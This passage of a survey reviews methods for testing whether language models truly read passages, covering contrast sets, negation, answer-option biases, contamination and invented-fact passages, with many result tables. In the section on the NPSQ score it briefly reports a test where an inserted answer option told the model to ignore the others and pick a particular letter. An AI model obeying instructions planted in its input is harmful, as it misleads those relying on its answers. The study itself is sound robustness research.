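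In Ravichander and colleagues' tests, UnifiedQA evidently responded to changes in the scope of a negation, but not reliably enough. Among questions it had answered correctly for the original passage, it gave the right new answer in 63% of the cases where the scope edit changed the answer. A model that ignored the edits would have scored zero on these cases. Where the correct answer stayed the same, UnifiedQA wrongly changed its answer in only 9%. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that the model is not sensitive to changes in scope, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

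### True and false claims about new novels

Contrast sets can also test whether a model has understood a whole book. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, a set of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, all but four of them novels and stories published in 2023 or 2024. For each pair, someone who had read the book wrote a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. A model receives the whole book, on average about 98,500 words, and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly.

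In an example on NoCha's website, one claim is that a character called Nusis can work out what kind of portal a key opens, and the other is that she can't. The second is true because the "key" is really a cure for a poison.

To check the claims, the researchers had other readers of six of the books judge 152 claims. These readers agreed with the claim writers on 148, or 97.4%. Even if the four disagreements all fell in different pairs, the readers got about 95% of the pairs right.

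Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. The last column of the table shows how many pairs each model would have got right if its mistakes on true claims had been unrelated to its mistakes on false ones.

| Model (2024) | True claims right | False claims right | Both right | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 75.9 | 55.8 | 58.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2 | 64.7 | 49.4 | 53.2 |
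| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 59.7 | 83.7 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3 | 83.5 | 41.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2 | 78.8 | 40.2 | 45.1 |

All five scored slightly below the expected figure. This happens when a model tends to give the same verdict on both claims, as it would if it couldn't find the relevant facts and defaulted to "false". The closed models, which include these five, also did worse when the evidence was spread out. They got 59.8% of pairs right when one or two sentences were enough to decide, but 41.6% when a reader needed the whole book.

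The models sometimes reached a correct verdict despite misreading the book. When the researchers checked explanations for books they knew, they found errors in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations for correct verdicts and 22% of GPT-4o's. But some verdicts marked wrong are defensible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim about a "benevolent" ghost because the book never explicitly calls her benevolent, although she spends much of it helping the heroine.

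These scores are more than two years old and probably understate what current models can do. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested newer models on texts of up to a million characters, longer than most of NoCha's novels, and required both the right answer and the right evidence. When the answer depended on a single fact, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at every length, and GPT-5 scored 100% at most lengths and 94% at the longest. Models lost more accuracy when they had to combine several facts, which nearly half of NoCha's pairs probably require. The questions were not paired, so these results can't replace new NoCha scores.

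### How newer models handle negation

The strongest results for recent models come from logic questions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote questions in several ways, including adding a double negation, flipping a negation and switching to the passive voice. A question and its rewritten versions form a family, and family consistency measures how often a model's answers within a family are logically consistent with each other.

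OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was consistent on 96.9% of the families. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the families, which rose to 85.4% with high reasoning effort. The larger GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% with or without high reasoning effort, but most of its failures with reasoning involved one type of question, about quantifiers such as "all" and "some". Without those questions, it reached 99.7% accuracy and 97.7% consistency. So some recent models can track the effect of negation on an answer almost perfectly, at least in short logical texts.

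Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found much weaker performance on a different task. They added "not" or a similar expression to questions from six benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning and picture understanding. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", so any other city would be a suitable answer. They then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly changed its answer for the negated version.

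| Model | Changed its answer (%) | New answer of the right type (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6 | 97.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9 | 87.2 |

When the models changed their answer, they nearly always gave something suitable, such as another city. But GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated the original answer about half the time. The open models repeated it more often when they had been more confident. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four open models and found that "not" weakens the retrieval of the original answer and strengthens a default alternative, such as Paris. If the original answer has strong enough support, the model still gives it.

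This is good evidence that "not" can have too little effect on a model's answer, but weaker evidence about reading. The edits change questions rather than passages, and hardly anyone would ask for a city that isn't the capital of Spain, so a person might well assume that "not" was a mistake and answer "Madrid". The logic questions make it clear that the negation matters, which may be one reason models do much better on them. A CondaQA passage is somewhere in between, since its negation is part of an ordinary text but a reader has to notice it unprompted.

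### Habits, ambiguity and missing distinctions

People who edit items have habits, just as the original writers did. If editors mostly reverse an answer by inserting "not", a model can learn to reverse its answer whenever "not" appears, without working out what the word negates. Ravichander and colleagues looked for such patterns in CondaQA. A BERT model trained to identify the type of edit from the passage alone was right 34.4% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Without the passage, UnifiedQA answered 52.3% of the questions correctly, and adding the type of edit to its input raised this only to 53.9%. These checks can't exclude subtler habits, but they make it unlikely that editing patterns explain much of the scores on CondaQA.

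Edits can also produce odd or ambiguous texts. In their survey, Ho and colleagues classify both the contrast sets and the altered football reports as unnatural, meaning unlikely to occur in the real world. That seems too harsh for a sentence like "she almost scored", but some edited items are flawed. One Quoref passage says that the agent Matt Helm has to stop the villain Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". In the edited version, Helm has to stop him "even though he is armed with spy gadgets". The question asks who has the gadgets. A careful reader could answer "Tung-Tze" both times, because the first wording is ambiguous and the second points to the villain. Items like this may account for some of the seven points that people lost on Quoref.

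The most basic limitation is that edits cover only the distinctions their writers thought of. Schlegel and colleagues tested six kinds of change and left out others, such as adjectives like "fake" that cancel the noun they describe. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can show that a model misses a distinction but can't confirm that it makes all the distinctions it should. The same is true of any finite test, including the original one. A model could in theory rely on surface cues and still answer correctly after many different edits it wasn't trained on, but each additional kind of edit makes it harder to say what those cues could be.

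## Reordering, replacing and removing answer options

Answer options record what a reader has understood, but they are also part of the text that a model processes. They can contain surface cues, and a model that sees them side by side can reach an answer by comparing them.

Comparing options can help a model choose correctly, but it can also let irrelevant options affect the choice. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, an online model for choosing among options. Jev was right 85.4% of the time when it picked from a list, but 78.5% of the time when it answered a yes/no question about each option and the option with the most probable "yes" counted as its choice. Its choices from a list depended on the other options listed, while adding irrelevant options hardly changed its yes/no judgments.

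Fine-tuned encoders typically score each option separately, while LLMs usually receive all the options together. The same edit can therefore test different things in the two kinds of model.

### Letters and positions

A reader who understands a question will pick the right answer even when the options are reordered. LLMs don't always do so. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (2024) tested each question with its three options in all six possible orders. Llama 3 70B chose the same option every time on 90% of the questions, but Yi 34B did so on only 49.4%. This measure is strict, since choosing a different option in just one of the six orders counts against the model.

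A model might favor a letter, such as A, or a position, such as the top of the list. Letter and position normally coincide, but labeling the options in an unusual order, such as C, A, D, B, separates them. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes this bias mainly to letters. The models tested gave some letters a higher probability whatever the options were. Preferences for positions were weaker and varied with the model and the task.

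The same paper introduces PriDe, a correction that estimates a model's preference for each letter and removes it from the predictions. It needs no answer key and little extra computation. It resembles centering, but centering assumes that the right answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters. A correction can avoid that assumption by rotating the options of some items, so that each option appears once under every letter, and measuring which letters the model still favors.

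In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) wrote a test of nonsense questions, on which a model can do well only by picking up patterns in the format. LLMs relied to different degrees on the options' letters, their positions and the distribution of right answers among the solved examples in the prompt. Nowak and colleagues therefore give every option the same label and have the model reply with the full text of its choice instead of a letter.

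A preference for certain letters is a weakness, but we can infer little from it about whether a model understands a passage. In the experiment with six orders, the order mattered significantly less on questions that the models answered correctly. This suggests that letters and positions mostly affect the answer when a model is unsure.

### Options that attract a model whatever the passage

Some options attract a model because of their wording. Lin, Zou and Ding (2021) looked for such options in the RACE dataset in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*. They had BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa models trained on RACE score each of 8,372 options from the dataset as a possible answer to 346 questions about other passages.

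For each irrelevant option, Lin and colleagues calculated an interference score, the share of questions on which the model scored that option above all four real ones. For an ideal reader, every interference score would be 0. Most options scored above 0, and a few reached about 0.8, so a model would have chosen them on about four questions out of five. Lin and colleagues call these "magnet options". The strongest combined other options, like "all the above", but ordinary statements also interfered. "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" had an average score of about 0.34.

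The researchers then replaced one distractor in every item of the RACE test set with a magnet option. The table shows accuracy in percent for the large versions of the models.

| Model | Original | With "A, B and C" | With the sentence about the movie |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.1 | 16.7 | 52.4 |
| ALBERT | 75.2 | 6.4 | 50.6 |
| RoBERTa | 84.6 | 29.7 | 79.8 |

Twenty people answered ten ordinary questions and ten with magnet options. They got 90% of the ordinary questions right and 94% of those with magnet options, so the magnet options did not make the questions harder for them.

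The option "A, B and C" had the largest effect, but its results are hard to interpret because it makes a claim about the other options. These encoders can't check that claim, since they score each option separately. At best, they can learn how often such options are right in the training data. The sentence about the movie is a fairer test because the passage alone is enough to reject it. Adding it removed about half of ALBERT's above-chance accuracy, but RoBERTa kept 92%. A strong encoder could therefore resist this magnet option most of the time, though even RoBERTa's five-point loss is odd for an option unrelated to the passage.

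The preferences seem to come from training on RACE. Before that training, the models favored some different irrelevant options. Adding a magnet option to every training item largely removed the problem. The smaller version of RoBERTa then scored 72.5% with "A, B and C" as the magnet, up from 16.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary items barely changed. With the sentence about the movie it scored 77.8%, compared with 72.3% on ordinary items. A model that rejects the magnet has only three options left, which would explain the higher score. The training also weakened the models' preference for 600 magnet options that it had not included.

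LLMs can compare the options, so wrongly choosing a combined option such as "All of the above" is harder to excuse. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) replaced a distractor with "All of the above" in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, fell from 46.0% to 5.9%, while that of Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 fell only from 76.9% to 74.7%.

### Easier options

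AdvRACE made the options harder by giving each item new distractors from the passage or from a text generator. *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2019) made them easier by replacing the three distractors of each RACE item with random options from other items. In the story about Alice's letter, the distractors might be about a football match, a recipe and the price of a computer. People who saw only the question and the options got 86.4% of 500 such items right.

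After the change, scores fell slightly or moderately for all five pre-BERT neural networks trained on ordinary RACE items, from between 41.8% and 44.1% to between 37.9% and 43.6%.

Failure is informative when the wrong options come from other items, because the test should then be easier. Harder distractors might lower anyone's score, and some might also be correct, but neither explanation applies to options about an unrelated subject. Even a crude program that looks for words from the passage should do better, since options from other items share fewer words with the passage. The networks must have been choosing largely on some other basis. A preference for certain options regardless of the passage, like the one Lin and colleagues later found in encoders, would explain the result.

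The networks also often answered wrongly when given much more obvious help. When the passage consisted of only the right answer, the best network scored 66.0% and the other four scored between 49.5% and 53.9%. But none of these networks was good at RACE to begin with, so we can't infer much from the experiment about models that score 90%.

Parikh and colleagues also tried removing options. The best network scored 44.1% with four options, 52.0% with three and 66.2% with two. They calculated that its relative advantage over guessing shrank from 76% to 57% and then 32%, which they took as a sign that fewer options hardly made the task easier. This measure is misleading because a perfect score is 300% better than chance with four options but only 100% better with two. As a share of the possible improvement over chance, the scores rise from 25% to 28% and then 32%, so the networks did benefit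 a little from having fewer options.

Annotators picked the most confusing distractor in each of 500 sampled items. Removing it instead of a random distractor raised the score of only one of the five networks, and the other four scored up to three points lower. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no evidence that the same options confused the networks and people.

Huang, Ren and Zhu, in *Combating Short Circuit Behavior in Natural Language Reasoning*, refined the idea by using only the right answers to other items as new distractors. If right answers tend to share some feature, such as careful wording, the new distractors have it too, so a model can't use that feature to find the right option. But the distractors are off topic, so a reader who uses the passage at all should find them easy to reject.

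Huang and colleagues applied this test to items that a model had already answered correctly. On ReClor, which tests logical reasoning about short arguments, the base version of BERT still got 50.9% of these items right, XLNet 62.9% and RoBERTa 70.2%. Some decline was inevitable because the models had guessed some of the original answers. BERT's original accuracy was 45.6%, and the simple guessing formula implies that about 40% of its right answers were lucky guesses. If it guessed again on those items and kept its other right answers, it would score about 70%. Similar estimates for XLNet and RoBERTa are 80% and 76%. All three models scored below these estimates, even though the items should have become easier.

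Training on items with such distractors raised the scores to 96–99%, but accuracy on ordinary ReClor items changed by less than two points. The models had probably learned to check whether an option fits the topic of the passage, which is a small part of understanding an argument.

### Longer options

*Stress Testing Generalization* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of option length in isolation. It used GPT-4o to write longer versions of the options in MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, without adding hints, and then lengthened either the right option or one wrong option. For example, "Paris" became "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine" in a question about the capital of France. The table shows accuracy on MMLU in percent.

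| Model | Original | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | 89.0 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 85.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4 | 94.1 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |

Small models were extremely sensitive to the length of the answer options, and GPT-4o was much less so. Qwen2.5 72B had almost the same original score as GPT-4o but lost five times as many points when a wrong option became longer. Models with similar scores can therefore differ considerably in how much they rely on a surface cue.

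The models may favor the option that stands out rather than length itself. When the researchers lengthened all the wrong options, the models tended to choose the right one, which was then the only short option.

The researchers checked 100 rewritten examples by hand and found a problem in only one, so flawed rewrites can't explain much of the effect. But they didn't test people, who may also prefer a detailed option when they are unsure. The models also answered knowledge questions, without writing out their reasoning. On a reading test, a model can check the options against the passage, so their length might matter less.

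### When the right answer is "none of these"

A model can often answer a multiple-choice question by picking the option that fits best, even if it couldn't produce the right answer itself. Replacing the right option with "None of the others" prevents this. In the item about Alice's letter, option D ("She already knew what it said") would become "None of the others". A reader who understood the story would reject the other three options and choose D, but a model that only picks the best match would probably choose B, the excuse about money.

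A model that chooses B may also have understood the story but be biased against answering "none". Exams often include that option as filler, and the model may have learned that it is rarely right. A low score on this test therefore can't, by itself, distinguish poor understanding from this bias.

*Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) provides evidence that models tend to avoid "none of the above" answers on a reading test. It adds questions to ReClor items about why each option is right or wrong. When "None of the above choices" was the right answer to one of these questions, accuracy was only 32.0%. It was 40.9% if the solved examples in the prompt included a case where "none" was right, and 13.7% if they didn't. A solved example can't teach a model to understand arguments, but it can show that "none" is sometimes correct.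 The two figures come from different parts of the test, which may not be equally hard, but that alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. Even 40.9% is low, so avoidance of "none" may not account for all the errors.

Kodavali and Singh ran the test on 12 open models with at most 14 billion parameters. In one version, "None of these" replaced the right option, and in the other it replaced a wrong one. Three of their four benchmarks test knowledge, but the fourth, MuSR, has questions about stories. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the models.

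| Test | Model | Original | "None" replaces a wrong option | "None" replaces the right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0 | 71.1 | 14.8 |
| MMLU | Phi-4 | 76.9 | 78.2 | 33.8 |
| MuSR | Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1 | 19.2 | 66.3 |
| MuSR | Phi-4 | 50.1 | 56.0 | 31.1 |

On MMLU, nine of the 12 models scored below the 25% expected from guessing when "none" was the correct answer, so they were avoiding that option rather than guessing. Most also did slightly better when "none" replaced a wrong option, presumably because they ruled it out at once.

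On MuSR, eight of the 12 models scored higher when "none" was right than on the original items. A bias towards "none" can produce such gains without better reading. Llama's accuracy fell by half when "none" was wrong, so it was evidently choosing "none" far too often in both versions. Kodavali and Singh report that models were biased towards "none" when an item had only two or three options, as in MuSR.

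Comparing the two versions shows, as a single score cannot, whether a model chooses "none" out of habit, equally often whether or not it is right, or uses the content of the item and chooses it mainly when it is right. On MMLU, Phi-4 answered 78.2% of items correctly when "none" was wrong, so it chose "none" at most 21.8% of the time. It chose "none" 33.8% of the time when that was the right answer, so it was at least somewhat sensitive to the difference. Llama's accuracy on MMLU isn't enough to tell whether it was sensitive too. For that, one would need to know how often it chose "none" in each version.

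In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) report how accurately models chose "none" on a mixture of mostly knowledge and math tests. A 70-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 chose "none" in 58% of the cases where that was the right answer, and 85% of its "none" answers were correct. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, was much less selective, and only 21% of its "none" answers were correct.

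Another control is to ask for the answer before showing the options. If a model writes that Alice had learned the news from the signs on the envelope but then picks B, it understood the story and mishandled the options. If it writes that she had no money, it misread the story.

Removing the intended answer doesn't suit some reading questions. For example, "What is the best title for the passage?" always has a best answer among the titles offered. Deleting the intended title may make the second-best one correct, so a model that chooses it has made no mistake.

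### Multiple choice compared with free answers

The most drastic change is to remove the options altogether and let the model write its own answer. Raman and colleagues did this with 27 LLMs and questions from 15 benchmarks. They compared three procedures:

- The model sees the question and options, then reasons and answers.
- It sees only the question, reasons, and writes an answer.
- It reasons about the question alone, and only then sees the options and chooses one.

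Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher with answer options than without. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without options, so it could have gained at most 22.7 points.

Part of any such gap is due to guessing. To remove this part, the researchers define exploitation as

*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT × (*k* − 1)/*k*

where *A*_MC is accuracy with options, *A*_FT is accuracy with free answers and *k* is the number of options. Suppose that a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without. If it guessed on the 40% of questions it couldn't answer freely, the options would raise its score to 70%. The remaining 20 points are its exploitation.

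Nearly every model scored higher than guessing would explain, and reasoning models generally exploited the options more than others did. Working out a slightly wrong answer and picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. Options can also help in other ways, for example by letting a model test each number in an equation instead of solving it.

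Calling this "exploitation" is harsh, since checking a proposed answer is a useful skill. The gap may also include correct free answers that the grading software rejected. For example, it marked a number wrong if the model added decimal places that were incorrect. When models reasoned before seeing the options, as in the third procedure, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they did without options.

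These results apply to reading only indirectly. RACE was among the benchmarks, but the comparison required answers that software could check, mainly numbers and formulas. The researchers also removed questions that depended on their answer options, including those asking what one can conclude from the passage. A free-form answer about Alice's motive could take many forms, and someone would have to judge each one. Options probably help on reading tests too, but more by showing what kind of answer is expected than by giving the model something to calculate with.

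### Measuring how much the question changes the choice

Asking for free answers removes the options and therefore their influence. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, keep the options and try to subtract their influence. They calculate a model's score for each option with and without the question. They attribute the score without the question to the options, and the difference between the two scores to the question.

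They then compare the model's two top-ranked options. They call a decision choice-sensitive if the options contribute more than the question does to the first option's lead over the second. On MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag (a test of picking a plausible continuation), about 20% to 40% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the prompt listed the options. The share was 50% to 60% when the models instead scored each option as a continuation of the question, without seeing a list. Choice-sensitive decisions aren't necessarily wrong, or even different from what the question alone would suggest.

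To remove the influence of the options, Cho and colleagues propose a score called Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ). If *Q* is the question, *C* the set of options and *x* one option, then

NPSQ(*x*) = [log *P*(*x* | *Q*, *C*) − log *P*(*x* | *C*)] / [−log *P*(*x* | *C*)]

The numerator measures how much the question raises the log-probability of *x*. The denominator is the largest rise possible, which would make *x* certain. NPSQ is therefore 1 if the question makes an option certain, 0 if it changes nothing, and negative if it makes the option less likely. The option with the highest value counts as the answer. With invented probabilities, an item might look like this:

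| Option | Probability without the question | Probability with the question | NPSQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | −0.86 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.00 |
| C | 20% | 5% | −0.86 |
| D | 10% | 40% | 0.60 |

The model's ordinary answer is B, but it gave B just as high a probability without the question. Adding the question mainly raised the probability of D, so D is the answer under NPSQ.

Cho and colleagues tested the NPSQ score by replacing a distractor with an absurd option. When Llama 3.1 8B scored the options on HellaSwag as continuations, "Hello, everyone." had the highest raw probability on 93% of the items, but the highest NPSQ on fewer than 0.2%. The 93% mostly reflects a defect in scoring by raw probability, because short, common phrases are probable in almost any context. In a more realistic attack, the replacement option contained an instruction to ignore the other options and choose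 a particular letter. On MMLU, the model chose this option 27% of the time when answering ordinarily and 10% of the time when its answers were selected by NPSQ.

NPSQ also discards useful information. A model that isn't shown the question may still prefer an option because it is the only true statement on the list, and that preference reflects knowledge. When the prompt listed the options, NPSQ gave slightly lower accuracy than the ordinary method, because the options had pushed the model toward right answers more often than wrong ones. NPSQ also requires the probabilities a model assigns to each option, which many developers of closed models don't provide.

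None of the three tests has a passage. On a reading test, researchers could run each question with and without its passage to measure the passage's effect. A large shift towards the right option would show that the passage influenced the choice, but matching a few keywords could produce the same shift as understanding the story.

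## Telling reading apart from memory and background knowledge

A model can answer correctly without using the passage, even if the options contain no clues. As the item about the British postal reform of 1840 showed, the model may have memorized the item or know the fact from other texts. It may also have seen the passage, but not the question, during training. Contamination is the presence of test items or their source texts in the training data.

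Ordinary rewording can't separate these cases, because senders still pay in the reworded passage. Other changes can separate some of them. The table shows whether each kind of memory, used alone, would lead to the right answer.

| Test | Remembers the item | Remembers the passage | Knows the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, passage reworded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New question about who paid | No | Yes | Yes |
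| New question about a detail found only in this passage | No | Yes | No |
| Passage changed so that receivers still pay | No | No | No |
| Passage about a reform in an invented country | No | No | No |

A drop after rewording is also hard to interpret. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 questions from MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and treated lower scores as a sign of memorization. Qwen3-235B lost 13.5 points, but GPT-4o gained 8.9, and with so few questions, much of either change could be luck. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored only 29.2% on the original wording, so something probably went wrong with the test itself.

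Reddy M and Karmakar also hid a word of each question and had the models restore it. The models got the exact word 47% of the time on average. Reddy M and Karmakar count each success as evidence of memorization because a random guess would almost never be right. But language models learn to predict missing words from context, so they would often succeed on questions they had never seen.

### Exams in the training data

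Test items get into training data by several routes. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search tool for very large text collections, found items that test writers had taken from the internet, items copied into online quizzes, and items printed as examples in blogs and papers. The question about Alice's letter probably belongs to the last group, since it appears in the paper that introduced RACE.

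Training data often contain only part of a test item. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes between data that contain only the input and data that also contain the answer. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched C4, a collection of web text used to train several older models, for test inputs from a group of language tasks called GLUE, and found from less than 2% to more than 50% of them, depending on the task. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found that BoolQ, the set of yes/no reading questions, overlapped with a collection of educational web text because BoolQ's passages resembled text in the collection, not because the answers had leaked.

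Developers have sometimes disclosed contamination themselves. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that a faulty filter left several benchmarks in GPT-3's training data, and that OpenAI didn't test GPT-4 on the BIG-bench tasks because some of them had accidentally been included in training. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report* gives figures for 34 exams. Four had no contaminated questions, and in nine, more than 20% of the questions were contaminated.

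The evidence that current models have seen RACE is mostly circumstantial. Its questions came from public websites, and the dataset has been downloadable since 2017, so some of it is probably in training data. Outsiders can't check this for closed models. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025), which built a benchmark from preparation materials for English exams, lists possible overlap as a limitation for this reason. Even if a search of the training data finds a test item, the model may not have memorized it.

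### True, false and invented facts

Researchers can avoid the question of what a model has seen by changing the facts. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, started with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT answered correctly from memory. They gave each question three versions, each with a one-sentence passage:

| Relation to known facts | Passage | Right answer |
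|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. | women's rights |
| Contradicts | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights. | immigrants' rights |
| Invented | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | women's rights |

Basmov and colleagues asked GPT-4, LLaMA 2, Mixtral and two versions of GPT-3.5 to copy the answer from the passage, or reply "None" if it wasn't there. They scored the answers by word overlap.

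All the models scored almost perfectly on passages that agreed with known facts, but they could have answered those from memory. On contradicting passages, GPT-3.5 scored below 70%, as did GPT-4 with one of two prompts. LLaMA 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 with the other prompt were practically unaffected. All the models were nearly perfect on invented passages, so the sentences were easy enough to understand, and the conflict with memory must have caused the drop. In 93% of the errors on plain statements, the model replied "None". In the other 7%, it gave the memorized fact.

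Basmov and colleagues then changed each passage in five ways so that it no longer answered the question (the last two examples are reworded here):

- The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights.
- It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights.
- The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights.
- If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, their society might have become fairer.
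- If their society had been more progressive, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights.

The question was still what the Zogloxians fought for, so the correct answer was now "None". Apart from Mixtral, the models did fairly well with "did not". Most did worse with "unlikely", and all did much worse with "might have" and the two conditionals. In about 95% of ChatGPT's errors, it answered as if the passage were a plain statement.

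Background knowledge affected these answers too. A model influenced by memory should answer "None" less often when the underlying statement is true, as in "Mary Wollstonecraft might have fought for women's rights", and more often when it is false. Every model except LLaMA 2 showed this pattern, most strongly on the hypothetical versions. GPT-4 and Mixtral had seemed to follow the text regardless of what they knew, but these results show that they did so only when the text was simple. Many correct answers to passages that contradicted known facts were, in the researchers' words, "right for the wrong reasons", because the models answered "None" in response to the statement being false, not hypothetical.

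After reading 2,880 responses, Basmov and colleagues proposed an account of how the models decide:

- If a model judges that the passage doesn't answer the question, it looks for an answer in memory. If it finds none, it replies "None". If it finds one, it may give that answer or reply "None".
- If a model judges that the passage does answer the question, perhaps because it overlooked a word like "might", it compares that answer with memory. If the two match, it gives the answer. If they differ, it tends to reply "None", although LLaMA 2 more often gives the remembered fact.

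This would explain why remembered facts appeared most often after "did not", when a model correctly identifies that the passage contains no answer and takes one from outside the passage. But the researchers call it a hypothesis. They derived it from the same responses it explains and did not examine the models' inner workings.

The study has no human scores, which matters most for the hypothetical versions. Someone who reads that the Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights could reasonably copy "women's rights" as the closest available answer, since the only replies allowed are words from the passage or "None". Telling the models to rely only on the text raised their scores, but the gap between plain and hypothetical statements remained.

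### What newer models do

The models in that study date from 2023, and newer ones readily follow a false passage when prompted to. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) told four open models from the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 families to use a relevant document even if it conflicted with their background knowledge. The models answered "Tokyo" when given the sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo". On such false documents, each model gave the document's answer and named the document as its source at least 92% of the time.

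Afendulev and colleagues removed or replaced the document after the model had answered and then asked for the source of the answer. The model's report never changed, and further experiments showed that it depended on information stored while the model was answering. The models therefore weren't just checking their answer against the document afterwards. This doesn't make the reports a reliable way to find out whether a model has read a passage, and the researchers don't claim that it does. When a document contains a true and well-known fact, the answer is the same whichever source the model used, so nobody can use the answer to check the report.

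*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) used longer passages and harder questions. The passages were the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, with 12 questions on each. Some questions were answered directly in the text, some required arithmetic, working with dates or other inferences, and some had no answer in the passage. Software then made ten versions of each passage with invented names, dates and numbers. Rules kept the events in order and the sums correct, and prevented implausible details such as a person living to 800. An AI model drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them and changed almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

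| Model | Real facts (%) | Invented facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 88.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 |

All nine models did worse with invented facts. Claude's score fell by 3.4 points, which means it made 78% more errors. The drops were largest, often around ten points, on inference questions whose answers changed with the facts. Claude still correctly answered more than 92% of the questions about people and events that don't exist. Memory of the subject can't explain that, so this is strong evidence that the model gets most of its answers from the text.

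The remaining gap is harder to explain. When a model got one of the reasoning questions about an invented passage wrong, its answer matched the real fact only 1% to 3% of the time. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that models rarely recall the answer instead of reasoning. But a question about an invented space program gives a model little reason to recall Apollo, so the low rate doesn't measure how often the model relied on recall in the original version. As more of the names and numbers were replaced with invented ones, accuracy fell until about half had been replaced, then partly recovered. This suggests that a mixture of true and false facts is harder for models than pure invention. The test wasn't given to people, who might also lose track of unfamiliar names.

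False facts caused even less trouble in a simpler task. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had nine open models turn lists of facts into sentences. On a 1-to-5 accuracy scale, Kimi K3, an AI judge that agreed well with human ratings, scored the models only 0.049 points lower on false facts than on true ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed less well, put the difference at 0.177, so a poor judge can make the effect look more than three times as large. The models still made some clear errors, such as when the list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real date.

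Hypothetical statements may remain a problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on what follows from sentences with words like "might" and "probably", and only nine did better than a random baseline. But its questions test logic rather than reading, so they don't show how current models would do on the passages about the Zogloxians.

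### Passages that drift away from the training text

Invented facts remove familiarity all at once, whereas *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) studies what happens as a passage gradually becomes less like the text a model was trained on. As in their earlier work on Wikipedia edits, the researchers replaced the passages in reading tests with other versions from the articles' histories. They then looked up the article with the same title in the model's training data. They used a separate program to measure how similar the two texts were in meaning, and sorted the test items into ten bands by the highest similarity it found.

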